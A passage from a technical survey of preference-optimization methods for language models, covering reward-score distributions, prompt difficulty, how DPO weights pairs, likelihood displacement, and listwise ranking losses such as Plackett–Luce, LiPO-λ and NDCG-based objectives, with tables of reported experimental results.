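The study was about dividing a sampling budget among prompts, so it didn't count preferred and dispreferred responses. But its main results show how negative skewness affects the best response. When scores bunch near the top, further sampling seldom finds a much better response. The study's method gives more samples to prompts where they are likely to raise the top score. For Qwen on AlpacaEval, it typically beat an equal division of the budget 60% or 62% of the time with the other two reward models, but only 54% with ArmoRM.

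Negative skewness may be less common elsewhere. *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding when to stop sampling, treats it as an occasional problem. If a new score falls in the lowest 1% of the scores it predicts, the method replaces that score with its current estimate of the mean, so that one very bad response doesn't distort later decisions. A similar correction could make a mean split less sensitive to outliers.

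Scores can also form two clusters. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports this pattern for individual prompts with all three of its reward models. In one test, a Tülu 3 model wrote 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems. If the clusters are well separated, the mean falls between them, and the preferred responses are those in the upper cluster. If that cluster holds 80% of the responses, preferred responses outnumber dispreferred ones 4 to 1. The clusters may result from Bradley–Terry training, which pushes the scores of good and bad responses apart, according to the paper. In mathematics, they may also reflect correct and incorrect answers, in which case splitting at the mean would work much like checking correctness.

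Even for a single model and scorer, the shape of the score distribution can differ from prompt to prompt. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted the scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts against a normal distribution. The plots depart from the normal shape even after adjustment for each prompt's mean and variance.

### How much prompts differ in difficulty

When responses need a pass mark to count as preferred, easy prompts yield more preferred responses, so a dataset's ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses depends on its mix of prompts. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how easy each of more than 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts was for a model by taking the mean reward of ten responses.

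If a prompt's scores are roughly normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the share above a pass mark $c$ follows from the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - c}{s}\right)$$

A prompt whose mean score is one standard deviation below the passing mark has a pass rate of 16%, or about 1.3 passes in eight samples on average. If the mean is one standard deviation above the mark, the pass rate is 84%, or about 6.7 passes.

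Reward-model scores have no fixed zero, so mean reward isn't an obvious way to compare the difficulty of prompts. To check it, Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of 200 prompts from each quarter of the mean-reward ranking. They sorted the ratings into four groups, which agreed with the ranking in more than 85% of cases. Rankings from two reward models had a correlation of 0.72. Difficulty depends partly on the prompt and partly on the language model. Rankings for two language models had a correlation of 0.68, and more than 9,000 prompts, about 60% of the hardest quarter, were in that quarter for both models, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

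Their case for using only ten samples is weaker. They compared the distributions of mean rewards from 10 and 20 samples and cite a $p$-value below 0.05 as further support, but in the test they used, a low value is evidence that the two distributions differ. This doesn't show that ten samples are too few, because with so many prompts even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

The researchers then used DPO to train some models on the hardest quarter of prompts and others on an equal number drawn from the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates, and those for models trained on the easier prompts are averages over three draws.

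| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (fine-tuned version) | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts helped less than easy ones for two of the models, but difficulty made almost no difference for Llama, which was the strongest at the start. Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts raised Tülu's win rate to 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full set and 33.5% for a random 30%. The 30% share was chosen because it scored best of several on the same benchmark, which probably overstates the gain. On Arena-Hard, the gain over the full set was smaller, at 1.3 points. With two other reward models, the gains on AlpacaEval 2 were 3.1 and 2.5 points.

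Using better preferred responses for the hard prompts didn't solve the problem. The researchers took the best of 20 samples instead of five, or used answers from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but the best result, 34.4%, only matched training on the full set.

Every prompt in these experiments supplied one pair, the best and worst of five responses, so unequal numbers can't explain the differences. When a pass mark decides which responses are preferred, hard prompts produce most of the dispreferred responses and easy prompts produce most of the preferred ones. Removing prompts to change the ratio therefore also changes the difficulty of the data. To change only the ratio, researchers would have to keep the same prompts and remove some of the responses to each.

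## Pairwise objectives and unequal numbers of responses

To train on a whole record with DPO, developers must expand it into pairs. This balances the upward and downward pushes in total but not for each response, and it gives some prompts much more weight than others.

### Expanding two groups into pairs

A prompt with $a$ preferred and $b$ dispreferred responses yields $a \times b$ pairs if each preferred response meets each dispreferred one. At the start of training, every pair pushes its preferred response up by one half and its dispreferred response down by one half. A preferred response appears in $b$ pairs and a dispreferred one in $a$ pairs, so the starting pushes add up to

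$$+\frac{b}{2} \;\text{ for each preferred response,} \qquad -\frac{a}{2} \;\text{ for each dispreferred response.}$$

The total upward push on the preferred responses and the total downward push on the dispreferred ones are both $ab/2$, whatever the ratio. With one preferred and seven dispreferred responses, the preferred response gets +3.5 and each dispreferred one gets −0.5. If seven are preferred and one is dispreferred, the dispreferred response gets −3.5. In the NADA data, the average accepted answer appears in about 2.3 pairs, so the upward push on it is about 2.3 times as strong as the downward push on the average rejected answer.

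Scoring mistakes therefore have the largest effect when they involve the response on the smaller side. If the scorer picks the wrong winner for a prompt with one chosen and seven rejected responses, all seven pairs train the model to favor the wrong response.

### How much each prompt counts

If the loss sums over all pairs, a prompt's weight is its number of pairs. For a prompt with eight responses, a 4:4 split gives a weight of 16, 3:5 gives 15, 2:6 gives 12, 1:7 gives 7, and 0:8 gives 0.

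With a pass mark, this ties a prompt's weight to its difficulty. Suppose each of $n$ responses passes independently with probability $p$. Two given responses, taken in order, are a pass and a failure with probability $p(1-p)$, and there are $n(n-1)$ ways to take two in order. The expected number of pairs is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[ab] = n(n-1)\,p(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = 1/2$. Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs gives every prompt with at least one pair the same weight. The expected weight is then just the chance that the prompt has both a pass and a failure. The table compares the two for eight responses.

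| Pass rate | Expected weight, summing | Expected weight, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 9.0 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 14.0 | 0.99 |

Summing gives a prompt of medium difficulty about five times the weight of a very hard one, while averaging gives it about three times as much. Summing also makes the gradients larger overall, but this matters less because common optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size.

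In a 1:7 prompt, averaging still leaves the push on the preferred response (+0.5) seven times as large as the push on each dispreferred one (about −0.07). In a 4:4 prompt, each preferred response gets +0.125 and each dispreferred one gets −0.125.

Keeping one randomly drawn pair per prompt gives the same expected gradient as averaging over all of the prompt's pairs, since every pair is equally likely to be drawn. The gradient is noisier, though, and if developers draw the pair once and store it, the other responses never enter training. Keeping the best and worst responses changes the expected gradient, because only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked responses then contribute to it for every prompt.

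### Why InstructGPT kept each prompt's comparisons together

Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfit when they shuffled each prompt's comparisons throughout the training data. They attribute this to repetition. A response ranked among nine appeared in up to eight separate updates, which has much the same effect as several passes over the data, and the model already tended to overfit after one.

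Treating all comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element reduced the eight updates to one, and validation accuracy also improved. Each batch held 64 prompts with up to 36 comparisons per prompt, or up to 2,304 comparisons in total.

Dividing the loss by the number of comparisons gives each prompt equal weight, but the model still trains repeatedly on the same responses if their comparisons are scattered through the data. Grouping each prompt's comparisons prevents this repetition but leaves the weights unequal. DPO datasets usually store each pair as a separate row, so expanding a 1:7 prompt into seven rows leads to the repeated updates that Ouyang and colleagues avoided, with the preferred response in every one.

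### All pairs of a full ranking

Developers can also skip the division into two groups and use every pair in a ranking. The response at rank $k$ out of $n$ then beats the $n-k$ responses below it and loses to the $k-1$ above it. Its net starting push is

$$\frac{n-k}{2} - \frac{k-1}{2} = \frac{n+1-2k}{2}$$

For eight responses without ties, this gives +3.5, +2.5, +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5. The pushes are close to zero in the middle, where a response wins about as many pairs as it loses. In the invented record they are exactly zero for the two 4s, because a tie produces no pair. The table shows what happens to each response under three expansions of that record.

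| Score | Best against all others | Above the mean against the rest | All ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| 8 | −0.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

A response ranked in the middle still affects training later on. If its implicit reward drifts upward, the loss gives more weight to pairs where it is the rejected response and less to pairs where it is the preferred one. The net effect is then to push its reward back down, which keeps it between the rewards of its neighbours.

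The starting pushes depend only on rank, and much of the gradient cancels. In a strict ranking of eight responses, the 28 pairs contain 14 units of upward push, but 6 of those units are cancelled by downward pushes on the same responses. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) gives both the all-pairs loss divided by the number of pairs and a version of DPO that uses only the best and worst responses. With the divided loss, the best of $n$ responses gets a starting push of $1/n$, or 0.125 for eight responses, compared with 0.5 in the single-pair version.

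### One pair or all pairs

When people supply the labels, each comparison costs money, while generating extra responses costs little. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) therefore propose generating a larger pool of responses and paying annotators to compare only the most informative pairs, chosen jointly across all prompts. Comparing every pair would be largely redundant, because eight responses form 28 pairs but have only seven independent differences in reward. For example, the difference between responses A and C follows from the differences between A and B and between B and C.

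Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one. Both bounds depend on the choice of pairs only through one matrix, which measures how well the comparisons determine the parameters that affect the final policy. They report that choosing pairs based on this matrix made better use of a labelling budget than common selection rules on synthetic data, IMDb film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data. Their model assumes that each comparison is labelled independently. Pairs expanded from scores don't meet this assumption, because a response that the judge overrates wins several pairs it should have lost.

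If a judge has already scored every response, the extra pairs require only more computation. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) tested whether they help by training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt (the best response against a random other), with three pairs (the best against each of the other three), and with all six.

| Pairs per prompt | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred to the one-pair model |
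|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.34 | 90.60% | – |
| Best against each other response | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| All six | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |

The paper concludes that using the best response three times helps somewhat and that using all six pairs is harmful. The figures are too close to support the second claim, and all six pairs gave the highest MT-Bench score of the three. The 58.1% is more interesting, but it comes from MT-Bench's 80 questions, so its standard error is probably between 4 and 6 points. A large difference between the first two rows would also be surprising, because pairing the best response with one random opponent gives the same expected direction of training as pairing it with all three.

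*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a similar test on a larger scale. Its developers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 by drawing more pairs from the same four responses per prompt. The extra pairs brought no significant gain after DPO, while adding new prompts improved results. They concluded that collecting prompts is a better use of effort.

In a much smaller experiment, a small gain disappeared with extra pairs per prompt. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to continue sonnets and measured how closely its text overlapped with the originals. With one pair for each of 65 prompts, DPO raised the score from 41.46 to 41.74. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, in which the rejected continuations differed only slightly, the model did not beat its starting score after any epoch. The paper attributes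 this to repeated exposure to a narrow set of prompts, the same problem that InstructGPT's batching rule addresses. But 65 prompts are very few, and a gain of 0.28 may be noise.

Results from image generation suggest that using all pairs might also fail to help because many of them are close in score. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) scored four images per prompt and trained with DPO on the pairs with the widest score gap, those with the narrowest, or all six. The widest-gap pairs gave the fastest progress and the best final result, the narrowest gave slow progress, and all six fell in between. DPO initially gives close pairs the same weight as clear ones, even though the labels on close pairs are less reliable.

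### How DPO can lower both probabilities

DPO's loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. Doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the dispreferred one therefore lowers the loss by the same amount as halving the first and cutting the second to an eighth of its original value. Both changes increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's fourfold.

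The second outcome is common in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training even as the loss falls, and the lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair.

Equal starting pushes can have this effect because responses share the model's parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. A small first step of gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which changes the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to

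$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

The first term is the effect of pushing the preferred response up. The second is the side effect of pushing the dispreferred response down, which is large when the two gradients overlap. The preferred response becomes less likely if the overlap exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which can happen only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. If the model had a separate adjustable score for every response, the first step could not make the preferred response less likely.

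Razin and colleagues derived a related measure that is cheaper to compute, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A hidden embedding is the vector from which a model computes the probabilities of the next token. $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the dispreferred response. A higher CHES predicts more displacement. To test this, the researchers ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and trained separately on five groups of 512 pairs, each from a different part of the ranking. The higher a group's CHES, the more probability the preferred responses lost, and in the groups with the lowest CHES they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement. In pairs with a high CHES, the dispreferred response was often the longer one.

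### Where the lost probability goes

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses. To see where it goes, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. The table gives the preferred answer's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that rose most |
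|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No"; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; Yes, Yeah |

The first row is harmless, but in the others a model trained to prefer one of two similar answers moved partly towards the opposite answer. Each token has its own vector, and training moves the model's hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. What the vectors for "No" and "Never" share cancels in that difference, and what remains can align with the vector for "Yes". Earlier explanations were long responses, large numbers of examples, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. None of these is necessary, since the effect appeared in training on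 a single example with one-token responses, and also in models without the fine-tuning.

The same thing happened when the researchers tried to make models refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to answers that complied, and a reward model ranked the two answers when both were of the same type. Both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Results were similar when the preferred answer in same-type pairs was chosen at random. The rejected refusals were still good answers to unsafe requests, and training against them evidently weakened refusals in general.

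Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES raised the refusal rates instead. The main comparison has no control trained on a random 5% of pairs, but training on less data can't easily explain an increase.

Razin and colleagues note that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following, since DPO improves many models there. Mathematics and code may be more sensitive to it because few answers are correct. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment*, DPO on reasoning data lowered Mixtral-8×7B's average on eight benchmarks from 56.3 to 50.1. The paper's own loss, NCA, trains each response's implicit reward separately. It raised the probability of preferred responses and brought the average to 57.9. The two losses differ in other ways too, so displacement may not account for the whole gap.

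### The role of the dispreferred response

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the dispreferred response. DPO's loss on a pair can approach its minimum if the dispreferred response's probability goes to zero, even if the preferred response's doesn't rise. They also argue, as Chen and colleagues did for gradient imbalance, that the dispreferred response dominates training because the logarithm is steepest near zero. However, DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. The shape of the loss explains why DPO allows the preferred response's probability to fall, but the overlap between gradients better explains what causes the fall.

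To observe the effect, Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of binarized UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell, but the dispreferred response's fell faster. Because 100 epochs is far more than is usual in practice, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

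*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun et al., 2025) also points to tokens that both responses share. Lowering the probability of such a token in the dispreferred response can also lower its probability in the preferred one.

### Proposed repairs

Most repairs change the balance between the two pushes. DPO+NLL adds a supervised fine-tuning term with weight $\alpha$, which always pushes the preferred response up. DPO-Positive, or DPOP, adds a penalty with weight $\lambda$ when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO, or BDPO, which replaces the policy's probability of the dispreferred response in the loss with a mixture:

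$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

In BDPO, $\lambda$ is the policy's share of the mixture. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture's probability for the dispreferred response can't fall below half the reference model's, so pushing the policy's probability toward zero soon does little more to reduce the loss. The table gives the starting pushes with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, along with the total scores of two Qwen2.5 models on IFEval, which tests how well models follow verifiable instructions.

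| Loss | Preferred | Dispreferred | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.5 | −0.5 | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPOP | +0.5, more if it falls | −0.5 | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO+NLL | +10.5 | −0.5 | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| BDPO | +0.5 | −0.25 | 27.15 | 74.28 |

DPO+NLL pushes up the preferred response's probability 21 times as strongly as DPO does, and its NLL term doesn't weaken as the probabilities of the two responses move apart. In the 100-epoch experiment, DPO+NLL drove the preferred responses' probability toward 100% and moved the policy far from the reference model.

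BDPO scored highest on IFEval with both models, and on school mathematics with the smaller model, at 29.95% against 27.45% for DPO. But each figure comes from a single run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so the standard error of a score is about two points. BDPO also permits some displacement. If the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the theory guarantees that the preferred response keeps at least $1 - \lambda$ of its original probability, which is half at the recommended setting.

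*DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, so the starting pushes become $+1/2$ and $-f/2$. Lv and colleagues' loss keeps the starting pushes equal but gives the preferred response its own target. The terms containing that response are lowest when its probability is twice the reference model's, so they push the probability back up if it falls. Their version for several responses averages over the preferred and dispreferred responses separately, so the total upward and downward pushes start out equal for any ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses, as they do in an average over pairs.

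### Whether more dispreferred responses make displacement worse

No published experiment appears to vary the number of dispreferred responses per prompt while tracking the probability of the preferred one. Cho and colleagues analyse only one pair per prompt and leave the case of several pairs to future work.

The first-step calculation suggests that number alone doesn't decide the outcome. With one preferred response and $b$ dispreferred ones, the change in the preferred response's log-probability is proportional to

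$$b\,\|g_w\|^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{b} \langle g_w, g_j \rangle = b\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \overline{\langle g_w, g_j \rangle}\right)$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for dispreferred response $j$ and the bar marks an average over them. The number $b$ sets the speed, but only the average overlap sets the direction, and dividing the loss by the number of pairs removes $b$ altogether. If the gradients didn't overlap and were equally long, extra dispreferred responses would even help. In a 1:7 prompt, seven eighths of the gap in implicit reward would come from the preferred response rising, compared with half in a single pair.

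However, the choice of dispreferred responses can change the average overlap. In the invented record, best against worst pairs the response scored 9 with the one scored 1. Best against all others also pairs it with the response scored 8, which may be a slightly weaker version of the same answer, like the second refusal in the safety experiment.

Adding pairs can also cause interference between prompts. According to Razin and colleagues, earlier experiments found more displacement with more training examples, and their theory shows that adding an example for a second prompt can lower the probability of the first prompt's preferred response, even when the two prompts have dissimilar responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes a similar effect in an experiment with 64 prompts, where the gradient from one pair affected related responses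 in others when many pairs were trained together. Both results concern more examples in general, so they don't isolate the effect of a 1:7 ratio.

Lv and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. They treat DPO as an estimate of how closely the policy matches a better model, and argue that its gradients are unstable when each prompt has few dispreferred responses. Their evidence for the instability comes from synthetic data with two correlated variables, and they tested only one dispreferred sample at a time.

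A direct test would keep the prompts and preferred responses fixed, train with one, three or seven dispreferred responses of similar overlap, and divide each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. The sonnet experiment comes closest, with one and five pairs per prompt. However, the larger dataset also had five times as many examples per epoch, and the reported results measure text overlap instead of the preferred responses' probability.

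## Ranking objectives over the whole list

A listwise objective lets the model process each of a prompt's $n$ responses once, instead of once for each pair that includes it. Listwise objectives differ mostly in how they treat the middle and bottom of the list, which matters when most of the responses are poor.

### Ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best of all $n$ responses, then the best of the remaining $n-1$, and continues until one is left. In each choice, a response's chance of winning is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. If $r_k$ is the reward of the response at rank $k$, the probability of the whole ranking is

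$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{r_j}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Substituting implicit rewards and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \Big[ \log \sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{\hat{r}_j} - \hat{r}_k \Big]$$

The original DPO paper mentions this Plackett–Luce loss but doesn't test it. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), by Song and colleagues, also uses the Plackett–Luce model. Liu and colleagues treat the two losses as the same, but *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) notes that the two losses define the reward differently.

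The starting push follows from the choices. All implicit rewards are zero at first, so in choice number $j$ each of the $n-j+1$ remaining responses has an equal chance of winning. The gradient pushes the winner up by 1 and pushes every response in that choice, including the winner, down by its chance. The response at rank $k$ takes part in the first $k$ choices and wins the last of them, so its starting push is

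$$1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n-j+1}$$

The table gives the result for eight strictly ranked responses, next to the pushes from expanding the ranking into all pairs.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | +0.88 | +0.73 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.12 | −0.22 | −0.72 | −1.72 |
| All pairs | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

Plackett–Luce pushes the first five responses up and concentrates the downward push at the bottom of the ranking. The last response receives 65% of that push, compared with 44% under the all-pairs objective.

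### When only the best response is acceptable

If the top-ranked response is good and the other seven are unacceptable, Plackett–Luce still begins by pushing up the responses ranked 2 to 5. Those pushes add up to 1.78, about twice the push on the only good response. A ranking doesn't show which responses are acceptable, so the loss treats this list exactly like one with seven good responses and one bad one.

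About 80% of the initial loss also comes from putting the seven unacceptable responses in order. The loss starts at $\log 8! \approx 10.6$, of which only $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ comes from picking the best response. The problem remains after the policy has learned which response is best. If the first response is far ahead and the rest are still level, the upward push on the second has grown from 0.73 to 0.86, because the first-choice term no longer pushes it down.

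A bad response that the loss pushes upward may not become more likely, since all eight probabilities can fall during training, as with pairs. But this loss doesn't help a developer who wants the policy to avoid responses 2 to 5.

### LiPO-λ

Liu and colleagues proposed a loss, LiPO-λ, that keeps the pairs but weights them by their importance to the ranking. It comes from research on search engines, where the task is to order documents by relevance:

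$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \, \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(\hat{r}_i - \hat{r}_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left| \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)} \right|$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the label of response $i$, between 0 and 1, and $G_i = 2^{\psi_i} - 1$ is its gain. The position of response $i$ in the list sorted by the policy's current implicit rewards is $\tau_i$. If all the weights were equal, the loss would be DPO on all pairs.

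The first factor gives a pair more weight if its labels are far apart, and the second gives it more weight if it affects the top of the list. For the same difference in gain, a pair in places 1 and 2 has about 21 times the weight of a pair in places 7 and 8.

All implicit rewards are zero at the start, so the initial positions depend on how the software breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, the position factor averages out, and the expected starting push on response $i$ is proportional to $G_i - \bar{G}$, its gain minus the list's average gain. For the invented record, with scores divided by ten, the average gain is 0.39. The responses scored 9, 8 and 5 are above this average, but the push on the 5 is only about 5% of the push on the 9. If one response had a label of 0.9 and seven had 0.1, LiPO-λ would push up only the response labeled 0.9.

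This advantage depends on labels that reflect real differences in quality. Liu and colleagues labelled each response with its average chance of beating the others in its list, according to a ranking model. If that model predicts every comparison with certainty, the eight labels are evenly spaced from 0.94 to 0.06, however bad the lower seven responses are. At the start of training, the loss then pushes up the top four responses.

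### How LiPO-λ compared with other losses

In experiments first published in 2024, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter T5 model and trained it separately with each of seven losses. PaLM 2, a Google language model, compared the trained models' outputs with reference texts. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue |
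|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 39.9 | 22.0 |
| Cross-entropy on each label | 49.3 | 25.7 |
| Softmax over the list | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| Hinge loss on all pairs | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

Plackett–Luce was no better than DPO on the same responses, so using the whole list at once isn't enough to improve results. LiPO-λ beat DPO by about three points on dialogue. On summaries it led by 1.2 points, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.1 on each figure. With an 11-billion-parameter model, it led by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

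Human raters saw a larger difference on summaries. They chose LiPO-λ's output as the best of three in 40% of cases, DPO's in 19% and Plackett–Luce's in 16%. On dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. LiPO-λ also came first in a test using human rankings of three responses from the OpenAssistant conversations, with 27.1% against 25.5% for DPO, but that test had only 155 prompts, so the lead was two or three prompts.

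Liu and colleagues also varied the list size on the summaries. Most of the losses did better with more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the list grew. Holding either factor of LiPO-λ's weight constant gave worse results than letting both vary.

### Losses built on NDCG

Search engineers often grade a ranking by its normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each response contributes its gain divided by a discount that grows with its place:

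$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2^{\psi_i} - 1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}$$

The constant $N$ is the highest value the sum can reach, so a perfect order has an NDCG of 1. In the invented record, with scores again divided by ten, swapping the 9 and the 8 lowers NDCG to 0.976, swapping the 2 and the 1 lowers it only to 0.9993, and swapping the 9 and the 1 lowers it to 0.72.

Poor responses have little influence on NDCG, even when there are many of them, because their gains are small and similar and the discount hardly changes from one low rank to the next. With one good response and seven equally bad ones, NDCG depends only on the good one's rank.

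NDCG can't serve directly as a loss because it jumps when two responses trade places and is flat in between. Zhao and colleagues replace the sorting step with a smooth version that gives each response a weight for every place in the ranking. These weights are all equal at the start of training, so the first gradient step pushes each response in proportion to its gain minus the average gain. LiPO-λ has the same pattern on average.

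The NDCG loss was tested with eight responses per prompt, some from UltraFeedback and some from a Llama 3 model, all scored by ArmoRM. Mistral-7B's average over four win rates against the starting model was 67.4% with DPO on the best and worst responses, 78.3% with DPO on all pairs, 79.4% with Plackett–Luce, 80.7% with the LiPO-λ weighting and 80.9% with the NDCG loss. Using more than one pair clearly helped in this experiment, but the LiPO-λ and NDCG results were nearly equal.

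The tail still seems useful for training. When Zhao and colleagues counted only the top four places, the win rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 64.3% to 61.9%. The trained models also got worse as they made the smooth version follow NDCG more closely. They suggest that many lists contained several good responses with similar labels, and that forcing these into a strict order made the model less likely to produce some of them. A closer fit also has more flat stretches, where the gradient is zero.

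*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduced DRPO, which uses a similar loss with a different smooth sorting method. Instead of the implicit reward, DRPO sorts by the average log-probability per token, with an added margin that grows with the distance between two ranks. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained models' answers over the preferred responses in the Anthropic data. All rows except the first two used lists of eight.

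| Loss | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Qwen1.5 1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.3% | 37.4% |
| DPO, one pair | 28.3% | 47.6% |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.9% | 56.2% |
| PRO | 28.4% | 37.6% |
| Plackett–Luce with implicit rewards | 35.7% | 55.1% |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| DRPO | 42.8% | 69.1% |

PRO did much worse than Plackett–Luce with implicit rewards, so results for one don't carry over to the other. DRPO scored highest, but only part of its lead is due to NDCG. When DRPO used ordinary implicit rewards, the smaller model scored 38.3%, which is not far above LiPO-λ given margins of error of three to four points. The exact discount seems unimportant, since four versions, ranging from $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ to $1/\tau^2$, scored between 40.4% and 43.4%.

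For Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, DRPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.5%, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ and 15.1% for DPO. The three methods had nearly identical MT-Bench scores.

### Using only the best or the top few

If the lower ranks are unreliable or irrelevant, a loss can leave them unordered. Tang and Feng (2025) call this approach ranked choice preference optimization in *Beyond Pairwise*. A judge picks the best response or ranks the top $k$, and the loss treats the others only as not chosen.

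The simplest version stops the Plackett–Luce series after $k$ choices. With eight responses and $k = 1$, it becomes a one-against-all loss with a starting push of +0.88 on the best response and −0.13 on each of the others. With $k = 2$, the top two get +0.88 and +0.73, and each of the other six gets −0.27. Setting $k$ to the number of acceptable responses therefore avoids pushing up bad ones, at least at the start.

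Tang and Feng's other version uses the Mallows-RMJ model, which depends only on the order of the responses. Each response's chance of being the judge's choice is a fixed fraction $\phi$ of the chance of the response ranked just above it. With five responses and $\phi = 0.5$, the chances are about 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%. After smoothing, the loss for a top-$k$ ranking is

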